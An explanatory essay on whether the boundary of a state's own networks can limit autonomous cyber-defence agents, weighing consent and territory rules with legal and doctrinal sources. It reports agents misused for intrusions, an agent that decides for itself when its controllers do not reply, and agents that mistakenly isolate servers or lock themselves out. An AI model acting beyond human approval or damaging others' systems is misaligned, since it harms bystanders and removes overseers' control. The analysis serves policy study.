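# Whether the boundary of a state's own networks is a workable limit for autonomous cyber defence

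## What an autonomous cyber defender does and where it might have to stop

Autonomous cyber defence uses software, called an autonomous defensive agent, to detect an intrusion into a computer network, choose a response and carry it out without a human approving each step. Governments want such agents because attacks now move faster than people do and skilled defenders are scarce, but they worry about what an agent might do to somebody else's computer. To address both concerns, a common proposal lets the agent act by itself inside the state's own networks but requires a human decision before it does anything outside them. A state's own networks are hard to define, however, because governments rent computers from private companies and keep some of their systems abroad. Attacks also come through machines whose owners don't know that anything is wrong.

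The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* defines autonomy as a system's ability to pursue its goal without direct or real-time human control. People still exercise control, but they do so beforehand. By that definition, even an ordinary firewall, which filters the traffic entering a network, is autonomous. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which software that runs a fixed list of steps is only automation, and an agent must choose among several permitted responses. The narrower definition is more useful here because it singles out the software that needs a limit. Anybody can read a fixed script in advance and see which machines it will affect, but when software chooses its own response, people have to set a limit on which machines it may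 affect.

*COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks against attack, sorts defensive agents into four kinds. Scripted agents follow fixed steps, and planning agents work out a sequence of steps from a running model of the network. Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error, usually in a simulation. The newest kind runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still called reinforcement learning the leading approach. But Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that a reinforcement-learning agent has a fixed list of things it can observe and do, so it has to be retrained for a network of a different size. According to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a defender built purely on a language model matched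 the strongest reinforcement-learning entry in a standard simulated contest without retraining. However, a fixed list of actions is also a kind of limit, and an agent that can type commands into any system it reaches has no limit unless somebody builds one.

### The machines involved

A server is a computer that provides a service to other computers, such as storing and delivering email. An IP address is a number that machines on the internet use to find one another. It identifies a point of connection rather than an owner, and it can be reassigned from one machine to another.

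A virtual machine is a computer made of software. One physical computer can run many at once, and each looks to its user like a separate machine. A cloud provider owns large numbers of physical computers and rents out their capacity, often as virtual machines, to customers called tenants.

A botnet is a group of other people's machines that an attacker has hijacked and controls through a command server. If an attacker routes an attack through a bystander's machine, that machine is called a compromised intermediary.

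### Six actions, from the nearest to the farthest

The most local action an agent can take is to isolate a machine, which means cutting it off from the network so that the intruder can go no further. Commercial products already do this, including Microsoft's Defender, which now has automatic isolation of compromised devices. An older Defender action, which Microsoft calls containing a device, blocks all communication to and from the suspect machine. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a practitioner's post about the May 2026 version, explains that isolation takes effect on the infected machine itself, while containment makes neighbouring machines block its traffic. An agent can therefore cut off a computer on which it has installed nothing, and it could be said to have acted on either that computer or its neighbours.

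Revoking a password reaches a little further. In practice, the agent disables an account and ends its open sessions. If an intruder uses a stolen staff account to enter systems the customer rents in Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's product disables the account and also revokes the Amazon session. The order starts in the customer's account directory and takes effect in another company's data centre, perhaps in another country. Microsoft specifies that this works only on outside platforms the customer has connected to the product.

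An agent can stop traffic to or from an internet address by blocking it at the victim's own firewall, even when the address belongs to a machine on another continent. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes a commercial version. Among research systems, the language-model agent of *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) responds to a ransomware infection partly by blocking all outbound traffic to the attacker's command server. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the agent reports the address it takes for a command server and a separate check compares the report with the agent's scope before a single block goes through. In the test, the attack did not spread beyond the machine where it had entered, and no files left the network. The paper also notes that traffic to an update or antivirus service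 can look much like traffic to a command server. A mistaken block could therefore cut defenders off from services they need for repairs.

Redirecting traffic can mean sending an intruder to a decoy on the defender's network, or changing the path of traffic on networks that other people run. Research agents use decoys. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set a language-model attacker against language-model defenders that could use decoys, change firewall rules and passwords, and isolate machines, among other powers. On practice networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when nobody defended and none against the best defensive set-up. The defenders did worse elsewhere. On a simulated corporate network, a small model noticed the attacker ten times faster than a leading model, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked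 itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

To delete malware from someone else's computer or disable an attacker's server, an agent has to enter a machine that the defender does not run. None of the products and research defenders above does either. The obstacle isn't mainly technical. In the same experiments, the small model removed malware from machines it was defending, and the commands would be much the same on someone else's. The Australian Army Research Centre recounts that in a closed 2016 contest organised by the US military research agency DARPA, the winning program patched its own software and exploited flaws in its opponents' software with no human help. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported from documents that the US military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries, which can hardly be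 called defence.

Ordinary practice is near the start of this range. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that all the offensive systems it reviewed could carry out some actions by themselves, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones. The defensive systems mostly handled alerts or ran predefined repairs. US Army agents now work inside the Army's part of the defence department's network, but *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes human operators checking the agents' work before the next task. Britain plans a national "Cyber Shield" in which attacking agents would probe systems for weaknesses and defending agents would protect them. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that one of the shield's six intended functions, fully autonomous repair of weaknesses, does not exist yet.

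### The NATO design of 2019

The idea of an agent that patrols a friendly network is older than today's language models. A NATO research group began work on it in 2016, and *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes the result. The reference architecture is a shared blueprint meant to let agents from different countries work together.

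The agent in the blueprint runs on a military vehicle, ship or drone. The group assumes that the enemy's malware will get in, and that jamming or radio silence will often cut the vehicle off from the experts who could deal with it. The crew has neither the skill nor the time. So the agent observes the vehicle's computers, works out what state they are in, plans, acts and checks the effects, while hiding from the malware. In one example, malware arrives on a maintenance computer and spreads from the system that steers the vehicle towards the one that handles battle information. Agents on the various systems warn each other and refuse changes to settings, then isolate their systems and start recovery.

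Kott and colleagues would let the agent take destructive action, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it resides and under rules of engagement. It could copy itself only from one friendly computer to another, in exceptional conditions its makers have specified. They accept that the agent may still break a friendly computer, and weigh that risk against the deaths enemy malware could cause in battle.

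The limits on the agent are weak in places. In one example exchange, the agent asks its controllers whether to delete a suspicious program, and if no reply comes it decides for itself. It can therefore act without human approval when communications fail, which is the situation it is designed for. The blueprint's list of active defences also ranges from slowing an intruder down to "under some circumstances, even attack", which is hard to reconcile with limiting the agent to one computer.

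The designers have little trouble with the term "friendly" because the computers they have in mind are all installed in the same vehicle. A government's mail system has no such physical boundary.

### The rule and the reasons for it

The rule lets the agent take internal actions alone but requires a human to approve external ones. An internal action is one on the state's own networks, meaning the systems the state counts as inside the limit. An action on any other system is external.

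Yazdinejad and colleagues give the closest current statement of this limit, though they write about power grids and the companies that run them. Operators define an "autonomy envelope" in advance. It lists the responses the agent may make without asking, the equipment it must never alter, how long it may act before a person renews its authority, and what it falls back on if its sensors fail. The agent must ask for authorisation or switch to a mode with less authority once elapsed time, uncertainty, estimated risk or effect on outsiders passes its threshold. The first triggers they list are actions that "affect external administrative domains". That wording can cover a block at the defender's own firewall, which is an internal action under the usual form of the rule but can still affect an outsider.

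The legal article *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* opens with both reasons for the rule. Seconds can determine how much damage an intrusion does, so machines should handle the response, and machines that go beyond mere defence must comply with international law.

There is strong evidence that cyber defenders need to act quickly. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected attackers using its model Claude to break into several networks at once with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues treat this as the first autonomous cyber attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) report in *When AI Agents Attack* that a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete all thirty-two steps of a simulated intrusion, although it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Some responses must also happen too quickly to involve a person, whatever the speed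 of the attack. According to Yazdinejad and colleagues, a power grid may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading, while the procedures for authorising such a step take minutes or longer.

The argument for requiring human approval outside the state's own networks is that the agent's mistakes there could harm others. The owner of a computer it damages never agreed to the risk, and a foreign government may interpret the damage as an attack. The Australian Army Research Centre argues that software that struck back across borders would need to make complex legal and factual assessments, and a wrong assessment could escalate a conflict.

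An agent's mistakes inside its owner's network may still affect people outside it. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes a case in which an agent sees a mass renaming of files on an important server, takes it for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, and customers lose their service. The paper's sample policy therefore sets further limits within the organisation's own network. The agent may isolate test machines on its own, but needs two people's approval before it acts on anything that serves customers. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise cites research that calls for explicit authorisation before irreversible actions, with no exception for actions inside the owner's network. An agent's freedom to act inside the network is therefore probably best understood as subject to whatever other limits the owner sets.

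### Four meanings of "own"

A state may call a computer its own because it owns the hardware, or because its staff control the machine (they can log in and change how it works). It may also do so because the machine's owner has authorised it to act there, or only because the machine is on its territory.

All four are true of a ministry's server in the ministry's basement, which may be why "own networks" sounds so definite. Elsewhere, only some of them may be true. A private power company's computers stand on national soil, but the state neither owns nor runs them. Britain's plan reflects this difference. According to The Record, the defending agents would operate across critical infrastructure under the control of the organisations that own it. An embassy's server can be government property but stand abroad. Control is the least reliable of the four, because an attacker also controls the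 laptops he hijacks, so by that test alone a botnet would be his own network.

### One attack, six machines

Suppose a ministry in country A keeps its mail on a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider whose data centre is in country B. An employee opens a malicious attachment, and the attacker takes over the employee's laptop and finds a mail administrator's password on it. The attacker then logs in to the mail server through two hijacked home routers, one in A and one in country C, so the connections look like people checking their mail from home. The attacker sends commands from a rented server in country D. At three in the morning, the ministry's autonomous defence agent detects that someone is copying entire mailboxes.

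| Machine | Who owns it | Who runs it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hijacked ministry laptop | The ministry | The ministry, and now the attacker | A |
| 2. Virtual machine with the mail | The provider, which rents it to the ministry | The ministry, as tenant | B |
| 3. Physical computer beneath it | The provider | The provider | B |
| 4. Hijacked home router | A household or its internet company | The same, and now the attacker | A |
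| 5. Hijacked home router | A household or its internet company | The same, and now the attacker | C |
| 6. Command server | A hosting company | The attacker, as tenant | D |

The agent could do something useful on each of these machines. It could isolate the laptop. It could disable the stolen account on the virtual machine and block the two routers' addresses there. Inspecting the physical computer might show whether the intruder had broken out of the virtual machine, but that computer also holds other tenants' data. Deleting the malware from the routers would close the attacker's path and benefit the households, though they had not asked for help. Disabling the command server would stop the orders to all three hijacked machines, at least until the attacker rented another server.

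The differences between these machines are small. The two routers may be the same model with the same infection, but on opposite sides of a border. The ministry's mail runs on a physical computer that is under someone else's authority. The attacker rents from a hosting company in D, just as the ministry does in B, and the company in D may know nothing about what its customer is doing.

Which of the six the agent may act on without human approval depends on the rule it follows. Under a consent rule, the test is whether the owner has authorised the action, and under a territory rule, it is which country the machine is in. Under an effects rule, the test is instead how much harm the action is likely to do and how easily somebody could reverse it.

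## The view that the limit should follow the owner's consent

Under a consent rule, a state's own networks are all the machines whose owners have agreed to let the agent act on them, regardless of where the machines are or who paid for them. A power company could bring its computers inside the limit by signing an agreement with the government, and remove them by ending the agreement.

The best argument for this rule is that it relies on authority the owner already has. The owner of a server can unplug it or wipe it, usually without asking anyone. An agent with the owner's permission does what the owner could have done by hand, only faster. The owner's consent also eases the two worries behind the demand for a human decision. If the agent makes a mistake, the computer it damages belongs to someone who accepted the risk, and a foreign government has less reason to treat the damage as an attack.

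The rule can also be applied to every machine. The U.S. Army War College's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (2023) points out that all of cyberspace belongs to somebody. It has no counterpart to the high seas, so in principle there is always an owner to ask.

Computer-crime law works in much the same way. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mainly punishes people for accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access they have. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Cybercrime and the Law* explains that the statute's fraud provisions require unauthorised access. Prosecutors can use the wire fraud statute against electronic fraud that doesn't involve unauthorised access. A company that runs a defensive agent with the owners' permission therefore needs no exemption from the law on unauthorised access.

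Some lawyers think this area of law focuses too much on entry. Matwyshyn and Pell, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, criticise its "trespass fixation" and propose a test that combines technical harm, intent and consent. Their criticism matters for defensive agents because software can seriously damage a computer without logging in to it.

Another advantage is that the agent doesn't have to identify the attacker. The main US military manual on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (Joint Publication 3-12, 2018), treats identifying the attacker as crucial before any action outside the defended network that goes beyond authorised self-defence. It warns that this takes a lot of analysis and often the help of other agencies. Inside a consenting owner's network, an agent can isolate an infected laptop without knowing whether a foreign intelligence service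 or a teenager infected it. It still has to judge whether there is an intrusion, and will sometimes be wrong, but a wrong guess about the attacker can't lead it to act on a machine whose owner hasn't consented.

### Two tests in the 2012 directive

The US government has already used a consent rule. Presidential Policy Directive 20, a top-secret White House document from 2012 that later leaked, was titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* and set out who had to approve which cyber operations.

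The directive defines network defence as work on a computer or network by its owner, or with the consent of the owner "and, as appropriate, the users". The main purpose must be to protect that system, the data on it or passing through it, or the equipment it controls. Any access the owners haven't authorised falls outside the definition. Government technicians who clean a bank's server at the bank's request are doing network defence, just as the bank's own staff would be. The directive's approval rules don't apply to network defence.

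It then defines a second class, defensive cyber effects operations, as operations other than network defence and intelligence collection that are meant to produce effects outside US government networks to stop an attack or an imminent threat. An effect here means manipulating, disrupting, degrading or destroying a system or the information on it, or denying people the use of it. The definition of this second class depends on where the effect occurs and doesn't mention consent.

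A reader could easily take the two definitions for the inside and outside of a single line, but they rest on separate tests. The bank's server is outside government networks, yet work on it counts as network defence because the bank agreed. Conversely, if one agency altered another agency's server without permission, the action would seem to fall into neither class. It would lack the owner's consent, but its effects would stay within government networks. (One could reply that the whole government is a single owner, which only moves the problem to the question of who speaks for it.)

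The two tests differ most clearly on what the directive calls nonintrusive defensive countermeasures. These belong to the second class, so their effects occur outside government networks. However, they require no access beyond what the owners or operators of the targeted computers have authorised, and they may create only the minimum effect needed to deal with the threat. The directive gives no examples, but one might be sending an attacker's command server so many ordinary requests that it can no longer pass on orders. Nobody has logged in without permission, but the server has stopped working without its owner's consent. A ban on unauthorised access is therefore weaker than a requirement of consent, which must also forbid unauthorised harm if it is to protect owners.

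For operations in the second class, the directive required officials to obtain consent from the countries where they expected effects and from countries hosting the American computers used. The exceptions were military action the President had approved, self-defence with notice afterwards, and cases in which the President found a strong enough need. Officials also generally had to get computer owners' agreement before using such operations to protect their computers. The owner in that provision is the victim of the attack, so a bank's agreement to be defended does not show that the owner of the machine the operation targets has agreed.

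In an emergency, the directive also allowed the defence secretary or another department head to act without the President's prior approval to prevent imminent loss of life or serious and lasting national damage. This applied only if network defence was insufficient or too slow, and the action had to be limited and nonlethal. A senior official therefore still had to decide whether to act outside government networks.

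The White House acknowledged in September 2018 that it had replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The new memorandum is classified and reportedly gives more authority to the head of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters. A law firm's note, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, describes it as mainly a way of delegating power over offensive operations. It isn't publicly known whether the memorandum keeps the 2012 definition of network defence. The directive is still good evidence that a large government could write its rules around consent, but it may not reflect current American policy.

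### Internal measures and response actions

Joint Publication 3-12 divides the US military's defence against active threats into two kinds of mission. Most are internal defensive measures, which take place within the defended network and include rerouting traffic, restoring damaged systems and isolating infected ones. A standing order authorises these measures in advance for the Pentagon's own network. The rest are response actions, which take place outside the defended network without the permission of the affected system's owner. Each response action needs a coordinated military order that takes account of its scope and the rules of engagement, and some could amount to a use of force.

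This is close to the rule proposed for autonomous agents, which would have standing permission to act inside the network and need a specific decision to act outside it. But a response action must be both outside the defended network and without the owner's permission, and some actions meet only one of these conditions. If an allied ministry invites American forces to clean its mail server, they are working outside their own network with the owner's permission. Under the doctrine, once a commander has orders to defend the ally's server, it becomes part of the defended network and work on it becomes internal.

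The Joint Chiefs of Staff include both leased and owned systems and services in the Pentagon's network. They concede that many critical functions, including cloud storage, depend on commercial suppliers over which the department has no direct authority. A tenant and a provider each control part of a rented cloud system, so including a service in the network doesn't settle who may authorise an agent to change it.

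The same publication sorts cyberspace into three colours. Blue covers the areas that the United States and its partners protect, plus any others that American forces may be ordered to protect. This definition would be almost useless as a limit for an autonomous agent, because American forces might one day be ordered to protect nearly any computer. The standing order, however, covers only the Pentagon's network.

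Red covers whatever an adversary owns or controls. To control a machine, the adversary must be able to direct it to the exclusion of others, so a hidden presence on it isn't enough. This strict definition is a sensible way to deal with hijacked laptops, which an attacker could otherwise be said to control. Everything else is gray, including a home router that still serves its household while an intruder is also using it. Being gray is little protection in itself, though, since forces with the proper authority may operate in gray areas as well as red ones.

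A newer edition, which the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-12, Cyberspace Operations* dates to 19 December 2022, has replaced this one too. It is unclassified, but DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) reported that only people with a Defense Department access card can read it. The U.S. Army War College primer appeared a year later and probably follows the new wording. The primer's blue area covers systems that the US government or a "US person" owns or controls and other areas the forces have orders to protect, so a partner country's systems are blue only while such orders are in force.

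The new definition is tighter than the 2018 version in that it requires an actual order, not just a possible one. But it also moves away from consent, since an American household's router is blue because the household is American, whether or not anybody there has agreed to let the military defend it. The Air Force summary also lists an updated definition of response actions, so the 2018 condition about the owner's permission may have changed. DCDC, the command that directs the defence of the Pentagon's network, still runs internal defensive measures across 45 areas of that network.

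### The "defensive measure" in the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 mainly covers sharing threat information, but it also contains a consent rule for private companies. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* explains that the Act authorises them to operate "defensive measures" and gives them some legal protection when they do. Any organisation, including a government body, can also consent to a private company monitoring and securing its systems. A state that hired a contractor to run its defensive agent would be in roughly that position.

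In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a defensive measure is an action, device or technique, applied to an information system or the information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or a weakness. A measure doesn't qualify if it destroys a system, makes it unusable, provides unauthorised access to it or substantially harms it, unless the system belongs to the company using the measure or to another party that is authorised to consent and has done so. A company may therefore destroy its own server to stop an intruder, or a customer's server if the customer agreed, but not a server belonging to someone who hasn't consented.

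This wording closes the gap that the nonintrusive countermeasures left open. Flooding a stranger's command server until it stops working would fail the test even though nobody had logged in. Because of the word "substantially", however, the test doesn't exclude a measure that harms a stranger's system only slightly, so somebody has to judge how much harm is too much. Below that threshold, the Act works like an effects rule.

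The Act's legal status has been unstable. Congress gave it ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that Congress revived it on 12 November until the end of January 2026. It then lapsed for several days before Congress extended it to the end of September. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a further stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want to extend its liability protections through 2035. One obstacle, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech.

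For about six weeks in 2025, a contractor could have had every owner's permission and still lacked the Act's protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that without the Act's explicit authorisations, the market for security services sold to other companies may collapse. It also notes that the Act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence, and that its definitions don't explicitly cover devices such as home routers, which states and criminals now attack.

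### Baldoni's proposal

*Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) proposes applying similar ideas to AI. It responds to an August 2026 White House memorandum that lets vetted companies help act against foreign criminal groups with written government approval. The article starts with AI agents that misbehave or come under an attacker's control. The company hosting such an agent can often stop it directly, which a government can't.

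Baldoni would have governments decide in advance when a provider may step in, and allow the provider to take narrow, reversible steps on systems it controls. The provider could revoke the agent's access, isolate the resources the agent uses, suspend the agent or put a system into a safe mode. If containing the problem required more, public authorities would take over. Defensive agents would likewise have advance permission for limited categories of action, such as blocking connections, revoking credentials, isolating systems and redirecting traffic. Entering the systems of an adversary or a third country would need government authorisation.

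The proposal is attractive because the party with the technical means to act is also the one with permission. Besides requiring consent, it limits effects ("narrow and reversible") and territory ("third country"). It also relies on the provider's control of a system, even though customers may depend on that system. When a cloud company suspends a customer's AI agent, the customer has probably consented through the terms of service. Redirecting traffic is also a loose category, because it clearly happens on a system the defender controls only when the intruder is sent to a decoy at home.

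### When the consent is doubtful

Asking for consent is meant to make owners weigh the risk. If they sign a contract without doing so, they may not recognise it as consent. Suppose a hospital joins a government protection scheme, and a clause deep in the contract allows "all necessary measures" to secure its systems. The agent then isolates the server that holds patients' records. The hospital authorised this when its lawyer signed the contract, but nobody there ever weighed the risk.

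A government can deal with much of this by asking for narrower consent. The 2015 Act already supports this approach, because it requires the owner to have consented to the operation of the measure in question. The hospital's agreement could list password resets and the isolation of office computers, and leave out the records server. The agent would then have to wake somebody more often.

Narrower contracts do less to protect a hospital's patients. The 2012 directive required users' consent only where appropriate, and a hospital cannot realistically consult every patient before disconnecting a server. An owner can accept a risk to its own property, but harm to the people who depend on that property needs some other limit.

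Consent may also come from somebody who had no power to give it. A branch manager might sign for computers that head office leases from a finance company. The 2012 directive is inconsistent about whose permission counts. It requires authorisation from a system's owners for network defence, but a countermeasure can count as nonintrusive if either the owners or the operators have authorised the access. The owner and the operator may be different companies with different interests. The attacker in the ministry's case, who holds a mail administrator's password, might also use it to send the agent a message cancelling its permissions on the mail server.

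The best reply to doubts about consent is to settle beforehand who may give it, and to get it in writing. The version of the 2015 Act that passed the U.S. Senate required written consent from an authorised representative before a private company could monitor a federal agency's systems. If an agreement names that person and requires any change to go through a channel outside the defended network, a stolen password won't be enough to change the agent's limits. When two parties each hold part of the authority, it is safer to require both signatures or to restrict the agent to what the consenting party controls.

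Owners can also withdraw consent. If a company does so while the agent is rebuilding an infected server, the agent must either leave the job half done or carry on without permission. In other cases, nobody notices that consent has ended. If a ministry gives up a rented server and the provider passes the address to another customer, an agent working from last week's list could isolate that customer's machine.

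Setting permission to expire unless the owner renews it helps with the unnoticed changes. A forgotten entry then eventually leaves the agent with too little authority, which is usually safer than too much. For half-finished repairs, the owner can agree at the start to a few closing steps that the agent may take after receiving notice that permission has ended, such as restoring the last working settings.

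All these replies depend on an accurate register of who has agreed to what, and until when. With such a register, the consent rule can withstand the objections. Keeping the register takes more work than the phrase "own networks" suggests, but it is ordinary administrative work, and most of it can be done before an attack.

### The six machines under a consent rule

In the attack on the ministry's mail, the consent rule lets the agent act alone on two of the six machines.

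| Machine | Who could authorise the agent | May it act without a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hijacked ministry laptop, in A | The ministry | Yes |
| 2. Virtual machine with the mail, in B | The ministry, as far as its contract lets a tenant make changes | Yes, within the contract |
| 3. Physical computer beneath it, in B | The provider | Only if the provider has agreed |
| 4. Hijacked home router, in A | The household or its internet company | No |
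| 5. Hijacked home router, in C | The household or its internet company | No |
| 6. Command server, in D | The hosting company | No |

The agent may isolate the laptop even though the attacker also controls it, because control without permission doesn't count under this rule. On the virtual machine, it may shut out the stolen account and the two routers. Blocking an outsider's address, which was hard to classify as internal or external, is clearly allowed here because the ministry may decide whose connections its own mail server accepts, and the block changes nothing on the routers. At worst, an employee who lives in a household that uses one of the routers can't read their work mail until the morning.

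These steps should be enough to stop the copying at three in the morning. If the attacker comes back through another router with another password, the agent can block that one too. The actions the rule forbids would mostly make the attacker's next attempt harder, and they can usually wait for a person. The permitted steps would not be enough if thousands of hijacked machines were flooding the ministry's connection with traffic, because a firewall at the ministry's end can't clear a line that is already full. The 2012 directive kept external operations in reserve for cases like this, where network defence was too weak or too slow.

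The ministry lacks authority over the physical computer and the command server, but others have it. The ministry's agent can alert the cloud provider, which can inspect its own hardware, perhaps using its own agent with the kind of advance permission that Baldoni suggests. The hosting company in D can switch off the attacker's server without hacking anything. The attacker, as its tenant, would object, but few people would give that objection any weight. The server may not even be red under the 2018 military definition, because the hosting company can still direct it and so the attacker's control is not exclusive. The main difficulty is that the hosting company may not act quickly, since it may not answer its email for two days, or may not care.

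Nobody has asked the two households for consent, and they probably don't know that their routers are infected. If an internet company owns the routers and its contracts let it manage them remotely, one agreement with that company could bring thousands of routers inside the limit, although the families using them would have agreed only through a clause they had never read. Without such an agreement, the agent must leave both routers alone. A consent rule treats the two households alike, even though the government of A makes the law for only one of them.

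## The view that the limit should follow national territory, and the problem of systems kept abroad

Under a territory rule, the agent may act by itself only on systems physically located in its own state. In the attack on the ministry's mail, it may therefore act by itself on the infected home router in country A but not on the one in country C, regardless of what either household wants.

The best reason for drawing the line at the border is that other governments already recognise it. International law divides authority among states mainly by territory. A state can make laws for the machines on its soil, order their owners to disconnect them and let its courts compensate people it has wronged. It usually needs another state's permission to carry out such official acts abroad. The government of C can tell whether a damaged machine is in C, but it can't check a consent rule that depends on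 contracts between A's ministry and its suppliers, because it can't read them. If A keeps its agent at home, officials in C never have to work out whether a foreign program that broke one of their servers was acting in defence or attacking.

In a 2021 position, the German government denies that there are any "cyber borders" separate from physical ones. It reasons that people do everything online through physical equipment, which always has a location. The position appears in CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, a collection of national statements kept by a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn.

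Territorial authority also covers machines whose owners nobody can reach. If a household in A never answers its letters, A's parliament can still pass a law about infected routers, as Japan has done, or a court can order a clean-up, as American courts have. But a state's authority over a router doesn't automatically pass to the state's software. A's parliament has the power to decide who can alter a router in A, but it may not have used that power. The territory rule is therefore more plausible as an outer limit, within which the agent still needs permission under domestic law.

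### Sovereignty in the Tallinn Manual

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to apply existing international law to cyber operations. Nineteen experts agreed on its rules, which do not bind governments. In their view, a state has sovereign authority over the cyber infrastructure on its territory, subject to its international obligations. This authority covers private equipment, so a family's router in C is subject to it just as C's own ministries are.

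The manual's Rule 4 forbids states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Schmitt, who directed the project, and Vihul, its managing editor, explain in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that the experts saw two ways to break the rule. An operation can infringe the other state's territorial integrity, or it can interfere with or take over its government's functions, such as collecting taxes or running elections. Physical damage infringes territorial integrity, and so does a loss of function that requires physical repair, such as replacing hard drives. The experts couldn't agree on whether milder effects do.

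Suppose A's agent deletes the attacker's malware from the router in C. It damages nothing, and the router probably works better afterwards, so the action falls in the area where the experts disagreed. One of the older cases that Schmitt and Vihul rely on suggests that good intentions would not excuse it. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships. The Royal Navy came back a few weeks later and swept the channel without Albania's permission. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions, but also held that the British sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. An agent that cleans a foreign router likewise enters without permission to remove something dangerous that has already done harm. The parallel isn't exact, because the agent only sends commands, whereas the Royal Navy sent ships.

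Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, a serving and a former senior lawyer at the US Department of Defense, argued that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on coercive intervention in a state's affairs, and forbids nothing by itself. Schmitt and Vihul reply that the court has twice found a violation of sovereignty without finding an unlawful intervention or use of force, which would make no sense if sovereignty weren't a rule. This is a good answer for ships and soldiers but a weaker one for remote operations, and Schmitt and Vihul concede that a state may have a reasonable case for entering a foreign system if doing so causes neither damage nor loss of function.

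### National and regional positions

France's view is close to the strictest. Under its 2019 position, a state breaches French sovereignty if it carries out any cyberattack on French systems or produces any effect on French territory by digital means. CCDCOE's editors read this as covering any unauthorised entry. The African Union's common position of January 2024 is at least as strict and more explicit. According to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), it treats any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure on foreign territory as unlawful. It also rules out enforcing the law on foreign soil in response to unlawful cyber activity coming from there, even if nobody is harmed. This is very close to what a defensive agent does when it follows an attack back to its source.

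The United Kingdom takes the opposite view. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means. On this view, cleaning the router in C would be unlawful only if it broke some other rule, and it seems unlikely to count as coercive intervention when the router is a household one. Few allies agree, though the United States gives the British view some support. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a 2026 study by the lawyers Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, who found that 27 of NATO's 32 members have now taken a position, 17 individually and 10 only through a joint EU declaration. Most treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break.

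Between the two ends, governments disagree about how much harm to allow. Canada stated in 2022 that an operation probably doesn't violate sovereignty if the owner only has to restart the machine or reinstall its operating system. New Zealand would allow necessary defensive measures abroad with "minimally destructive effects", and CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that it repeated this view in 2025. Both governments would probably accept cleaning the router. Slovenia's 2026 position is harder to apply. It counts even a temporary loss of function as a violation, generally if the state intended the harm, and an agent that restarts a router interrupts it on purpose but not to cause harm.

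A UK Supreme Court judgment from July 2026 would now make it harder for a British official to argue that entering a computer abroad leaves the other country's sovereignty untouched. *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* concerned two Bahraini dissidents in Britain, who allege that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with spyware from abroad. Foreign states normally have immunity in British courts, but not for injuries caused by "an act or omission in the United Kingdom". The judges held by three to two that hacking a computer in the UK is an act in the UK wherever the hacker is, and that it interferes with the country's territorial sovereignty. They compared it to an explosion set off by a drone under foreign remote control. The court was interpreting a statute about immunity, on facts it assumed to be true, so it didn't overrule the government's reading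 of international law.

Lord Leggatt's dissent matters for how a government would word a territory rule. He argued that people act where they are, even if the effects occur elsewhere, so a hacker who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain. Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026), in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, point out that the European Court of Human Rights has placed the interception of foreigners' messages in the country doing the intercepting. American courts remove a foreign state's immunity only if the entire wrong took place in the United States. On Leggatt's reading, an agent told to "act only on national territory" could wipe a server on another continent, as long as the agent itself ran at home. The rule therefore has to refer to the location of the machine that the agent changes.

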